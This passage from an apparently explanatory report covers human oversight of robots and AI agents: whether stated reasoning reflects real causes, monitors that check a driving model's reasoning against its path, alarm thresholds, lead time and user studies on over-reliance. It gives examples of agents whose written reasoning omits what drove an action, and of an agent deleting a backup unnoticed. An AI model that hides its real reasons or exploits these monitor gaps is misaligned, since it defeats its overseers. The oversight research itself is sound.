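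The text mattered here because it was the only remaining input that named the right object. In Karnik and colleagues' tests, the instruction was correct and the cameras showed the gripper, so a sentence about what the gripper was holding gave the network little new information. Trinh and colleagues' own data show the same pattern. Corrupting only the reasoning lowered success by 19.3 percentage points on the tasks that shared a scene, and by between 3.2 and 6.2 points on three other sets, where the scene revealed more about the task. Jiang and colleagues had earlier found much the same for instructions, which robots ignored when the image was enough.

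This is awkward for safety because people most want to rely on the text when the robot has to respond to something it sees, and in those cases the network can often choose its movement from the image without the text.

Training may change how much a robot model uses its stated reasoning. *ARC* (2026) reports that the part of the model that generates movements gives little weight to ordinary reasoning text. This weight, called attention, was much higher after training on text that linked the current situation to the intended effect and the next movement. The paper treats attention as a clue to influence rather than proof of it, so models trained this way still need the causal test.

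### Software agents

Language-model agents that write code or use a computer also produce reasoning before they act, and their developers read it to look for misconduct. In 2026, developers generally reported that this is useful because agents often write out what they are about to do, but that the reasoning can omit things that influenced the action. They treat it as one source of evidence among several.

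An agent's stated reasoning may reveal more about its real reasons than a car's does. Trinh and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues, who argue that when a model can't complete a task without written reasoning, the necessary steps have to appear in the text. An agent tracing a fault through a large program may need to write down what it has found so far, whereas a car can brake for a pedestrian without writing anything. But software can also take many harmful actions without much reasoning. An agent can delete a backup with one command, for example, so its real reason for doing so need not appear in the text.

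### Planners and belief-desire-intention agents

Planners and belief-desire-intention agents largely avoid this problem because their explanations use the same numbers and symbols that the program used to choose the action. Changing those numbers or symbols can therefore change the choice. For example, lowering the medicine robot's penalty for passing people changed its choice.

A reason can be the real one and still be false. Suppose the planner counted six people in the short corridor, but three of them were drip stands. The robot takes the long corridor and explains that six people were in the way. This explanation is false, but it passes the causal test, because the robot would have taken the short corridor if the planner had counted three.

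Programmers can also give symbols misleading names. A programmer might call a belief "lift 2 out of service" and have the program set it whenever the lift takes more than a minute to arrive. On a busy morning, lift 2 is slow, so the robot takes lift 3 and logs that lift 2 was out of service. An investigator who trusts the log will send a technician to a lift that works. The symbol caused the choice, but its name is inaccurate, because the lift was working and the program had measured only a delay. To discover this, the investigator has to read the rule that sets the belief and compare the log with the lift's records.

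Many current robots combine a readable plan with a learned network that carries it out. Such a robot's log may correctly show that the planner selected stopping for a patient. But the network controls whether the wheels stop, so the engineer has to test separately whether it follows the plan, by changing the planned step and watching what the robot does.

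## How an auditor uses an explanation to stop a failure early

The medicine robot is carrying insulin to ward 4 along a straight corridor when it starts to drift left, toward a patient in a wheelchair. The supervisor has to notice the drift, find the cause, choose an intervention and confirm that it worked. An explanation helps most with finding the cause, because the drift looks the same whatever is behind it.

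### One movement, four possible faults

Suppose the supervisor's screen shows the robot's destination, list of nearby objects and planned path next to the camera picture. The robot's drift could come from a fault in the goal, a belief, the plan or the motor control, and each fault needs a different correction.

| Fault | What the supervisor finds | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The robot is heading for ward 6, on the left, because somebody entered the wrong ward | The destination |
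| Belief | The list contains a person on the right, but the camera shows nobody there | The list, by making the robot scan again |
| Plan | The destination and the list are correct, but the path cuts close to the wheelchair to save two seconds | The path now, and the penalty for passing people later |
| Motor control | The planned path is straight, but the robot isn't following it | The hardware, so someone has to take the robot out of service |

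The wrong correction can use up the time left to prevent a failure. Rerouting a robot with a dragging wheel doesn't help, because it can't follow the new route any better than the old one. If the robot has the wrong destination, a safer route will still take the insulin to the wrong ward.

Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, point out the same problem with robot arms, where one small movement may be a normal approach, a correction after a missed grasp or aimless wavering. Their model, LM-X, outputs its next movements together with a prediction of its longer motion up to the next meaningful event, such as closing the gripper on an object. If the predicted motion leads to the wrong object, the model has probably chosen the wrong sub-goal. If it leads to the right object but the immediate movement departs from it, the fault is more likely in the execution. Lou and colleagues treat these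 diagnoses as hypotheses that only an intervention can confirm.

In the corridor, the supervisor sees that the list contains a person who isn't there. She can stop the robot before she is certain of this, because stopping is a sensible first move for all four faults. It delays the robot by a few seconds and gives her time to diagnose the problem. But stopping can create a new hazard, as when a robot stops in a fire door or a car stops in a fast lane, so the supervisor of such a machine may need to diagnose the problem first.

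She then makes the robot scan again. If the false person caused the drift, the entry disappears and the new path runs straight. If the entry disappears but the path still bends left, her diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, and the robot should stay where it is. This is a small version of the causal test of stated reasoning, except that it changes a belief instead of a sentence. She should also watch the next few metres, because a correct path doesn't rule out a dragging wheel.

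### Sensitivity and the alarm threshold

Most of the robot's odd movements are harmless. It may drift left many times a day to make room for trolleys, and a supervisor who stopped it every time would severely disrupt deliveries. Signal detection theory describes this problem by distinguishing between how well an auditor can tell faulty actions from sound ones and how readily the auditor raises an alarm.

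Suppose each action arouses some degree of suspicion in the auditor. Faulty actions arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap. The auditor raises an alarm whenever suspicion passes a threshold. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty actions that the auditor flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound actions flagged by mistake. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two average levels of suspicion, in standard deviations:

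d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The formula assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of action. An auditor who guesses flags both kinds equally often and has a d′ of 0. Lowering the threshold raises both rates but doesn't change d′.

In an illustrative example, a fleet of robots takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them faulty, and three auditors each check every action. One has no explanations, one has explanations that help tell faulty actions from sound ones, and one has explanations that only make the actions seem reasonable.

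| Auditor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Faults caught | Total alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 60 | 1,050 |
| Useful explanation | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 80 | 575 |
| Reassuring explanation | 46% | 5% | 1.5 | 46 | 541 |

The reassuring explanation halves the false-alarm rate to 5% but leaves d′ at 1.53. Since z(5%) is −1.64, z(H) is 1.53 − 1.64 = −0.11, which gives a hit rate of about 46%. The auditor catches 14 fewer faults than with no explanation.

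A hospital could easily mistake the reassuring explanation for the useful one. Both cut false alarms from 990 to 495, and overall accuracy rises from 89.7% to 94.9% with the useful explanation and to 94.5% with the reassuring one. The two differ clearly only in the number of faults caught. To measure that, the hospital has to find out about the faults its auditors missed, for example by planting known faults.

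The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. At the best threshold, the suspicion is more likely for a faulty action than for a sound one by a factor equal to

(odds against a fault) × (cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost of a miss)

The odds against a fault are 99 to 1. Without explanations, the factor at the auditor's threshold is about 2.2, which is right if a miss is 99 / 2.2 = 45 times as bad as a false alarm. With the reassuring explanation, the factor is about 3.8, which is right if a miss is 26 times as bad. The explanation has made the auditor behave as if missed faults mattered little more than half as much, although nobody decided to make that change.

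An explanation raises d′ only if it contains something that differs between faulty and sound actions. The list entry beside the camera picture looks different when the person does not exist, but the statement "I am keeping left to pass a person" is the same either way. Even then, 86% of the alarms in the example are false because faults are so rare, so the usual response to an alarm should be minor, such as slowing the robot while someone looks.

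### Lead time

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late. Lead time is the time between the first sign of a failure and the moment at which harm can no longer be prevented. The supervisor has to fit several things into it:

time to spare = lead time − (noticing + reading + deciding + acting)

Suppose the robot moves at one metre per second, needs half a metre to stop, and starts to drift when it is 8 metres from the wheelchair. The lead time is 7.5 seconds. If the supervisor needs 2 seconds to notice, 4 to read a sentence of 16 words, 2 to decide and 1 to press the stop button, she is 1.5 seconds too late. The screen might instead give her the same information by marking the false person on the camera picture. If she takes this in within half a second, she has 2 seconds to spare.

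A driver supervising a car has even less time. At 15 metres per second, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. If the driver gets the first sign 60 metres from a stopped lorry, the driver must start braking within 41.25 metres, or 2.75 seconds. If noticing, deciding and moving a foot to the pedal take 1.5 seconds, that leaves 1.25 seconds for an explanation, enough for perhaps five words. A warning tone and a marked obstacle would work better. The driver needs any longer explanation before the trip, for example that the car sometimes describes a stopped vehicle but fails to brake for it.

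Lou and colleagues measured how early a robot model, LM-X, could warn of a failure. LM-X estimates how uncertain it is about each movement, and an alarm sounds when this uncertainty rises sharply at three consecutive steps. The researchers recorded ten failures on each of seven physical tasks, including folding cloth and inserting a battery. They set the alarm threshold so that 10% of successful runs raised a false alarm. On average, the alarm sounded 1.54 seconds before the failure began, with task averages from 1.39 to 1.85 seconds. A version trained only on the individual tasks, without earlier training on more than 20,000 hours of robot data, gave 0.93 seconds of warning.

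Software can slow an arm in a second and a half, but a person can hardly read anything in that time. Lou and colleagues haven't yet used the alarm to trigger a recovery. The false-alarm rate would also be a burden in a hospital. Relay Robotics' figures imply about one failed delivery in 500, so a robot with a 10% false-alarm rate per run would raise about 50 false alarms for every failed delivery. The alarm also marks the start of a failed task, which may come well before any harm, or after it if the robot has already hit something.

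### Reviewing a Mars rover's plan before it runs

Someone who plans tomorrow's operations can use a much longer explanation than a driver can. For example, nobody can supervise NASA's Perseverance rover live, because a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach it (Anthropic, *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*). The team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) therefore has to find mistakes before it sends the plan. The mission aimed for a five-hour planning cycle from the day of landing (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*). That is short for planning a day's work on Mars, but several thousand times longer than the driver's 2.75 seconds.

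The Mars 2020 rover team gives its scheduling program, Copilot, a list of activities with their constraints. Copilot places them one at a time in order of priority and never moves one it has already placed. If an activity doesn't fit, Copilot leaves it out, and a second program, Crosscheck, explains why. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) reports that both programs were part of the rover's daily operations by March 2021.

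*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes how Crosscheck reruns the scheduler on shorter and longer parts of the priority list to find the earliest point at which the activity would have failed. Changing anything placed after that point can't help until the earlier failure is fixed. Crosscheck then looks for the smallest set of constraints that together leave no time for the activity. It tries each constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and in realistic plans it has never needed more than three. If the constraints leave a time, Crosscheck checks whether the activity failed for lack of energy, power, sleep or heating.

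Each answer points to a different repair:

- The activity's permitted hours end before an activity it depends on has finished. The team can extend the hours or move the earlier activity.
- The rover has to have its drill stowed, and no earlier activity stows it. The team has to add one that does.
- The battery would fall below its minimum charge. The team can open a list of earlier activities in order of energy use and move one of the largest.
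- The instrument would have to warm up at a time when its heater isn't allowed to run. The team has to change the activity's hours.

The energy list can mislead because it includes every earlier activity in the plan, even those that ran before the battery was last full and so can't have caused the shortage. Moving one of those wouldn't fix the shortage. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged the problem and intended to correct it.

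Agrawal and colleagues tested Crosscheck with its future users every week during development. In most cases, the short notes alone told users what they had to change, although people without a scheduling background found some terms unfamiliar and needed training. These results are encouraging, but they come from the tool's own developers, who report no comparison with planners who lacked it. Crosscheck explains why an activity is missing from a plan, but the more dangerous mistake may be an activity the plan includes. If nobody had written the rule about the drill, Copilot would have scheduled the activity with the drill out, and Crosscheck would have had no failure to explain. Agrawal and colleagues think users can usually spot a badly placed activity without help.

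The review before sending no longer settles the exact schedule. An onboard planner entered primary operations on 5 October 2023 (Parjan and Gaines, 2024, *In OBP We Trust*). It makes a new schedule when an activity fails or ends earlier or later than expected (JPL, 2025). By December 2025, it had carried out more than 12,000 activities over 700 Martian days (Chien, 2026, *Trusted AI on Mars*). People on Earth therefore approve a set of limits and a range of possible schedules. Agrawal and colleagues mention a companion tool for this, which displays many possible runs of one plan and how often each activity failed.

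The operators also had to learn what normal behaviour looks like. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that the onboard planner starts about 90% of activities as early as the team allows, even when a later start would save energy. Experienced operators expected cleverer scheduling, so the engineers taught them about this pattern. An operator who knows it won't mistake an early start for a fault, and is more likely to notice an unexplained late one. This general knowledge can raise d′ without any explanation of the particular action.

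A reviewer with time and a good simulator can also test a plan without relying on the reasons given for it. In December 2025, Perseverance drove routes that Anthropic's AI model Claude had planned. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables, according to *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). This check works even if the model's stated reasons are unfaithful, but not if the plan and the replica share a false assumption about the ground.

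### Checking a car's path against its reasoning

A driver doesn't have hours to check a car's plan, but software might compare the car's stated reasoning with its planned path before the car has driven far along it. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested this with the driving model Alpamayo-1.5, using 150 pairs of reasoning and path collected from simulated scenes rebuilt from real drives.

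They first checked whether the reasoning was reliable enough to check anything against. They counted it as reliable if it described the visible scene correctly and proposed a safe manoeuvre that followed from the description. Of the 150 texts, 50 failed. Among these, 43 contained a claim about the scene that was false or unsupported by the images, such as a vehicle "ahead" that was in the next lane. Seven proposed something unsafe and six were incoherent, with some texts failing in two ways. The reasoning was reliable in 61 of 75 lane-keeping cases, but in only 16 of 42 lane-change cases.

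When the reasoning is false, a consistency check would pass a path that matches it and flag a sensible path that departs from it. Yu and colleagues therefore removed the 50 unreliable texts by hand. A car on the road has nobody to do this, so the results below show what a monitor could achieve if a good filter removed unreliable texts first.

In 26 of the remaining 100 pairs, the annotators judged that the path didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. A path counted as inconsistent if, for example, it stayed in its lane when the stated manoeuvre was a lane change, or only slowed when it was a stop. Seven of the 26 inconsistent paths were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones (3%). A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about once in a thousand times. But the sample is small, with nine unsafe paths, and one annotator labelled most of it. The researchers also chose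 the scenes for variety, so the percentages don't estimate how often inconsistent or unsafe paths occur in ordinary driving.

The monitor gives the reasoning and the path to another AI model, the judge, which scores their consistency from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. In the simpler version, the judge receives the path as positions relative to the car's initial heading. The lane-aware version adds the car's distance from the centre of its lane.

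In one scene, Alpamayo's explanation was that it would move left around a rubbish bin, but its path ended 6.58 metres to the right. The lane curved right, and the car moved left within it, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left. The simpler monitor raised an alarm and the lane-aware one didn't. Manalu and colleagues' endpoint test had the same weakness as the simpler monitor.

Yu and colleagues compared the versions by their F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms:

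F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The four judges were Claude Opus 5.5, a leading commercial model; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a large open model; Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model; and Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities for a set of answers instead of writing text. The last three columns show the results with lane data.

| Judge | F1 without lane data | F1 with lane data | Hits, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 | Median delay |
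|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 21 | 4 | Not timed |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

With Opus 5.5, the lane data raised hits from 18 to 21 and cut false alarms from 15 to 4. d′ rose from about 1.3 to 2.5, so the judge became better at telling the cases apart and did not just flag fewer of them. The scoring instructions and examples also changed between the versions, so the lane data may not account for all of the improvement.

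The best monitor caught 81% of inconsistent pairs and raised false alarms on 5% of consistent ones, almost the same rates as the useful explanation in the illustrative example. Its alarms were right 84% of the time, but only because a quarter of the pairs were inconsistent. If 1% of 10,000 pairs were inconsistent, the same rates would give about 81 correct alarms and 535 false ones, so only 13% of alarms would be right.

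#### Errors and delays

As a safety alarm, the lane-aware monitor flagged all seven unsafe paths that were inconsistent with the reasoning, regardless of the judge used. The other two unsafe paths followed the reasoning, so even a perfect consistency monitor would miss them. Two simple monitors that ignored the reasoning flagged at most four of the nine unsafe paths. On a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, the lane-aware monitor flagged between 7 and 10, depending on the judge.

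The judge also flagged many safe paths, from 18 of 91 with Opus 5.5 to 38 with Jev. Some of these paths did depart from the reasoning, but harmlessly. The judge was wrong about others. Qwen rejected one path where the car was supposed to stop, because the car was still moving at a few centimetres per second. It rejected another because the car sped up slightly when it was supposed to keep its distance, although Qwen had no data on the gap to the car in front. An engineer could correct the second mistake by giving the judge the gap, much as adding lane data corrected the mistakes about curves.

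The slower judges would also take longer than the lead time. Qwen would finish judging a 6.4-second path 24 seconds after the car had driven it. DeepSeek would finish with 2.65 seconds of the path left. Jev is fast enough for a model that replans ten times a second, but it raised false alarms on 30% of the consistent paths.

Waiting for two alarms in a row can reduce false alarms, and it delays replanning by only a tenth of a second. With Qwen as the judge, it raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88%, but the hit rate fell from 88% to 60%. Yu and colleagues tested this on recordings, and nobody has yet shown that a car drives more safely when it responds to these alarms.

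### When software should filter what reaches the person

A person who supervises many machines can't read every explanation. Reading 10,000 at five seconds each would take almost 14 hours. If software with the best monitor's rates screened them first and passed on only those it flagged, the person would receive about 616, which would take 51 minutes to read.

The filter also discards some faults that the person never sees. If the person catches 80% of the faults that get through and wrongly flags 5% of the sound actions that get through, the filter and the person together catch 0.81 × 0.80 ≈ 65% of all faults, compared with 80% for a person who read everything at the same standard. Interventions on sound actions fall from 495 to about 27. This assumes that the filter and the person make independent mistakes. If the person tends to miss the same faults as the filter, fewer of the discarded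 faults are ones the person would have caught.

Filtering is therefore worthwhile when the person couldn't have read everything with the same care, which is nearly always true of a fleet but rarely of a single plan for the next day. The people responsible should still check a random sample of the actions that the software passes, because otherwise nobody will find out what it misses.

The filter's threshold should depend on how disruptive the response to an alarm is. Yu and colleagues suggest a strict threshold for a disruptive response, such as a fallback manoeuvre. With Opus 5.5, counting only a score of 1 as an alarm caught 7 of the 26 inconsistent paths, with one false alarm. For a response that disrupts little, such as saving the plan for review, they suggest a loose threshold. Counting any score up to 4 as an alarm caught all 26 paths, with about 50 false alarms. A hospital could use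 both thresholds, so that a strong alarm stops the robot at once and a weaker one adds the case to a list for an engineer to review.

When the lead time is shorter than a person's reaction time, the software should act by itself and explain afterwards. A robot that loses track of a patient behind a trolley should slow down without waiting for approval. The supervisor can then decide whether to let it continue.

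People have more opportunity to intervene with software agents, because an auditor can often hold the next step until someone has looked at it. *AgentForesight* by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describes an auditing model that reads a run as it happens and, after each step, outputs either "continue" or "alarm". The model is meant to detect the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned a failed run into a successful one. An alarm at that step leaves time to intervene before other agents build on the mistake. A diagnosis made after the run may come too late to prevent an irreversible action.

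Zhang and colleagues trained the auditor on about 2,300 runs in coding, mathematics and general tasks. When they tried to train it in a single stage, it learned to label every step safe, so they first showed it pairs of runs that differed only in the step with the decisive error. The finished auditor, a fairly small model, located errors more accurately than larger commercial models such as GPT-4.1. But a run counts as a failure only if the task is unsuccessful. An agent that completes its task but deletes a backup on the way would count as a success, as would the robot that delivers its insulin after pushing a drip stand aside.

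### What a live supervisor needs besides an explanation

Even a faithful explanation, delivered in time, can't stop a robot. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a supervisor can reliably reduce risk only under four conditions:

- Causal power: the supervisor can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- Epistemic access: the supervisor knows enough about the situation, the risk and the available actions.
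- Self-control: the supervisor is able to decide on an action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: the supervisor wants to reduce the risk.

Explanations contribute mainly to epistemic access, and the hospital has to provide the rest. A stop button that loses its connection in the lift gives the supervisor no causal power, however clear the screen is. Sterz and colleagues note that watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles may be so dull that a normal person's attention wanders. A supervisor in that state has lost self-control in their sense, and a longer explanation would probably make it worse. A hospital that judges its supervisors by how many deliveries arrive on time gives them a reason to dismiss alarms, which weakens their intentions.

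The conditions also depend on one another. A supervisor who has seen 50 false alarms since the last real one may stop looking at the screen, so a low d′ can reduce attention as well as detection. A supervisor who understands the fault but can only stop the robot has to stop it for every fault, even a wrong destination that a few keystrokes would correct.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treats oversight as both monitoring and intervention. Its framework includes live supervisors and engineers, as well as compliance officers, who can require changes when a system breaks the rules. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. The supervisor who stops the robot when it tracks a person who isn't there prevents one collision, but another supervisor will have to catch the same fault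 later unless her diagnosis reaches an engineer who can correct the tracking software.

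## What experiments show about people who are given explanations

The supervisor who spots a false entry in the medicine robot's list is an invented example, and real supervisors may do worse. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people notice a fault, name its cause, choose a remedy, predict what a system will do, or reject a wrong output. Explanations helped most when a robot had already stopped and the explanation was correct, and least when the system was wrong and people had to discover that themselves.

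### What researchers set out to measure

For years, few researchers asked whether explanations help people find faults. Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Agents and Robots*, reviewed 62 papers from 2008 to 2018 about agents and robots that explain their behaviour. They listed transparency as a motive for 28 papers, trust for 22 and debugging for only three, counting some papers under more than one motive. About 59% of the papers included a user study, often with a fairly simple scenario, and 32% had no evaluation.

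What counts as a successful explanation depends on its purpose. If researchers want to raise trust, an explanation succeeds when people believe the robot more. An auditor needs people to believe the robot less when it is wrong, and a trust questionnaire can't show whether they do.

Newer studies measure this better. Some make the system fail on purpose, and some have people bet money on a robot instead of rating it. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people told a robot which object to put on which plate and said "stop" if they noticed a mistake. The robot sometimes took the wrong object and sometimes chose the wrong plate, a mistake people could notice only later. Each person worked with the robot both with and without eyes designed to explain its actions. When someone says "stop" is close to what a hospital needs to know. But most participants in this field are still students or people recruited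 online, who have less practice and less to lose than a trained supervisor.

### Noticing a fault

People can miss a simple fault even when they know the task. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 326 people watched videos, without any explanation, of a robot arm whose task was to put a disposable plastic bottle in the bin. In one version, the arm put a reusable thermos flask in the bin and left the bottle on the table, but 42% of the people who saw this answered that the robot had successfully moved the plastic bottle.

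Before each video, participants bet $2 of their fee on either the robot or a coin toss, and stated their confidence. Violette and colleagues combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). The average score changed as follows after a failure:

| What the robot did | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 |
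| Froze | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put the thermos in the bin | +0.19 |

The evidence for a difference between these failures was weak after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses, and each version had only about 30 viewers. People watching a video may also miss things they would see in the room. The pattern is still worrying because a robot that has learned the wrong goal may do the wrong job smoothly. For example, a medicine robot that drives smoothly into the wrong ward could alarm people less than one that struggles to press a lift button.

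Without an explanation, people also raise false alarms. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) analysed 39 encounters between members of the public and a coffee-making robot. Some people mistook three intended behaviours for errors, including gripping a cup tightly and taking two cups at once. The second cup kept the filled one from being too hot to hold. A short explanation might well have prevented this mistake, though the study didn't test one.

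#### Spotting an agent that uses the wrong cue

An older experiment tested whether a picture of what influenced an agent could reveal a fault that its behaviour didn't show. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) trained two agents to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. They added pixels to the top of one agent's screen that encoded a strong player's most likely move, so the agent could copy the move without attending to the ball. The other agent's extra pixels were random, so it had to use the game itself. Both agents played well, and the researchers couldn't tell which was which by watching them play.

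They then made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output. The method blurs one small patch of the screen at a time and measures how much the output changes. Thirty-one students watched both agents play, first without the maps and then with them, and said each time which agent had the more robust strategy. The number who chose correctly rose from 11 to 18, and the number who chose the agent that relied on the hints fell from 15 to 8. With the maps, 21 students identified the extra pixels as that agent's main source of information.

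This is a large improvement on a fault that matters for safety, but 13 of the 31 students still didn't give the right answer. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the game a second time. The study tested only one pair of agents, and the misleading cue appeared as a separate row of dots. If a robot recognised a ward by its blue doors, the fault would be harder to spot on the map, because a robot that works correctly might also look at doors.

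*Exploratory Not Explanatory*, a 2019 paper, treats saliency maps as a way to form hypotheses about an agent rather than as explanations. It collects claims researchers had based on such maps, including one by Greydanus and colleagues that an agent playing Pong had adapted too closely to its opponent. An auditor who sees a bright patch over the doors should therefore change the doors and watch where the robot goes.

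### Naming the cause and choosing a remedy

The clearest benefit comes from a study in which people already knew that something had gone wrong. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, showed 70 people without robotics training a simulated robot that had to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Each case ended with the robot stuck for one of six reasons. Participants named the cause and chose a remedy for six cases without any explanation, then for twelve more in one of five conditions. Suppose the robot couldn't find the milk because something was in front of it. Depending on the condition, participants received:

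- no explanation;
- the failed action (the robot couldn't find the object);
- the failed action and its context (the object was hidden from view);
- the failed action and the last successful one (the robot had finished scanning before it failed to find the object);
- all three pieces of information.

Participants who received the context improved most. Based on the reported statistics and group sizes, their advantage over people with no explanation was large, at roughly 1.2 standard deviations for naming the cause and 1.0 for choosing the remedy. Their advantage in naming the cause was about 0.8 standard deviations over people who learned which action had failed but received no context. Knowing the last successful action also helped people name the cause, but the evidence that it helped them choose a remedy was weaker.

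The fullest explanation also helped participants with faults inside the robot, which they couldn't see in the pictures. This is encouraging for hospitals, where a nurse beside a stopped robot can see a blocked corridor but not a failed motion planner. A screen that shows only "navigation failed" omits the part of the explanation that was most useful in this experiment.

In a follow-up with 41 people, Das and colleagues used a neural network to write the explanations. They trained it on kitchen scenes and tested it in an office. People who read its explanations were much better at naming causes than people who read none, by about 1.6 standard deviations. Their advantage in choosing remedies was smaller and not quite statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the network's explanations were as effective as handwritten ones. They found no significant difference between the two,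 but with 12 to 15 people in each group they could easily have missed a moderate one.

These experiments don't show whether explanations help people detect faults, because every case contained a fault and the robot had already stopped. In the main study, the explanation was always correct, so people did best by believing it. If the robot had misdiagnosed itself, the same people might have chosen the wrong remedy just as confidently. The medicine robot could misdiagnose itself by reporting a blocked corridor when its list of nearby objects includes someone who isn't there.

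### Displays of plans, reasons and outcomes

The layered operator display described earlier comes from the situation awareness-based transparency model. Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed the model for people who supervise military robots. Its three levels cover what the machine is doing, why, and what will probably happen next.

In a 2016 experiment, Mercado and colleagues had people direct several unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent, which recommended a best and a second-best plan for each mission. Its first choice was wrong in three of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Each participant worked with three different amounts of information about the agent. With more information, people made better decisions about the recommendations and reported more trust, without a higher workload or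 slower responses. In earlier experiments, better decisions had required more work and time.

This result deserves weight because participants' measured decisions improved along with their reported trust. But they could catch the agent's mistakes because they knew the commander's intentions and the display let them see when a plan didn't fit. A hospital supervisor has the same advantage if she knows that ward 4 is closed for cleaning and sees it on the robot's route, but not if the screen relies on the same false map as the robot.

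In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) found in simulated environments that the effects of transparency and explanations also depended on how much the person and the agent relied on each other. Working on joint actions seemed to help people match their trust to the agent's reliability. In morally sensitive situations, people felt more responsible when the agent explained the possible consequences, but a supervisor who feels responsible for stopping a system may still stop it too late.

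### Rejecting a wrong output

Over-reliance means accepting a system's action or advice when it is wrong. In a recent experiment, explanations that included evidence against the system's prediction did not reduce over-reliance, although they would be expected to. *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer* (da Silva Ferreira, Zukerman and colleagues, 2025) analysed 141 people's answers about the missions of simulated planetary rovers. A program used the rovers' actions to predict which of six missions they were carrying out. Participants rated how likely each mission was, from 1 to 7, before and after reading an explanation of the prediction.

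One kind of explanation named the actions that had most influenced the program. The other, called a critique, also listed actions that didn't fit the program's conclusion. In one case, the program favoured missions 2 and 6. According to the critique, a soil-collecting rover had just driven towards places where neither mission needed soil, and every action so far would suit missions 1 and 4.

The table shows how likely, on average, people rated the correct missions. One group saw only critiques, while another saw the simpler explanation before each critique.

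| Program's prediction | Critique group, before | After critique | Both-explanations group, before | After critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.09 | 5.56 | 5.43 | 5.80 |
| Partly correct | 4.60 | 4.98 | 4.90 | 5.26 |
| Wrong | 4.23 | 4.23 | 4.61 | 4.79 |

The critiques helped by roughly 0.3 standard deviations when the program was at least partly right, but had no significant effect when it was wrong. They also didn't lower the ratings of incorrect missions. But people who saw both kinds of explanation rated critiques higher on five of six qualities, including how well the explanation helped them judge when to trust the program. A hospital that used a satisfaction survey to choose between the two would pick critiques, and might expect them to help people catch errors that they didn't help people catch in this experiment.

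This result calls for caution because, as da Silva Ferreira and colleagues suggest, their critiques may have been too mild and participants recruited online may not have been engaged enough. The program also displayed its uncertainty, giving its top-ranked mission in the example a probability of only 24%. A more direct warning, such as "The rover is driving away from the place this mission needs", might work better because it is easier to act on than a list of actions and requirements.

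#### People who know that the model is sometimes wrong

General warnings about errors don't solve the problem. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that a language model was right most of the time but not always. Each person answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's answer was wrong for exactly one of the four. Participants answered first, then questioned the model freely and could change their answers.

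People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done slightly better by accepting all its answers. On average, the odds they gave to the model's answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and still rose about 2.2-fold when it was wrong.

From the published figures, people ended up rejecting 72 of the 192 wrong answers (about 38%) and about 18% of the right ones. That gives a d′, a measure of how well they told wrong answers from right ones, of only about 0.6. Even this overstates their skill at checking, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 cases, people drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both.

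Half the participants also read arguments for both possible answers before they questioned the model. This is an obvious way to try to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. These participants moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit. Their stated probabilities were also less accurate. The method may make people more sceptical in general, which helps when the model is wrong but hurts when it is right.

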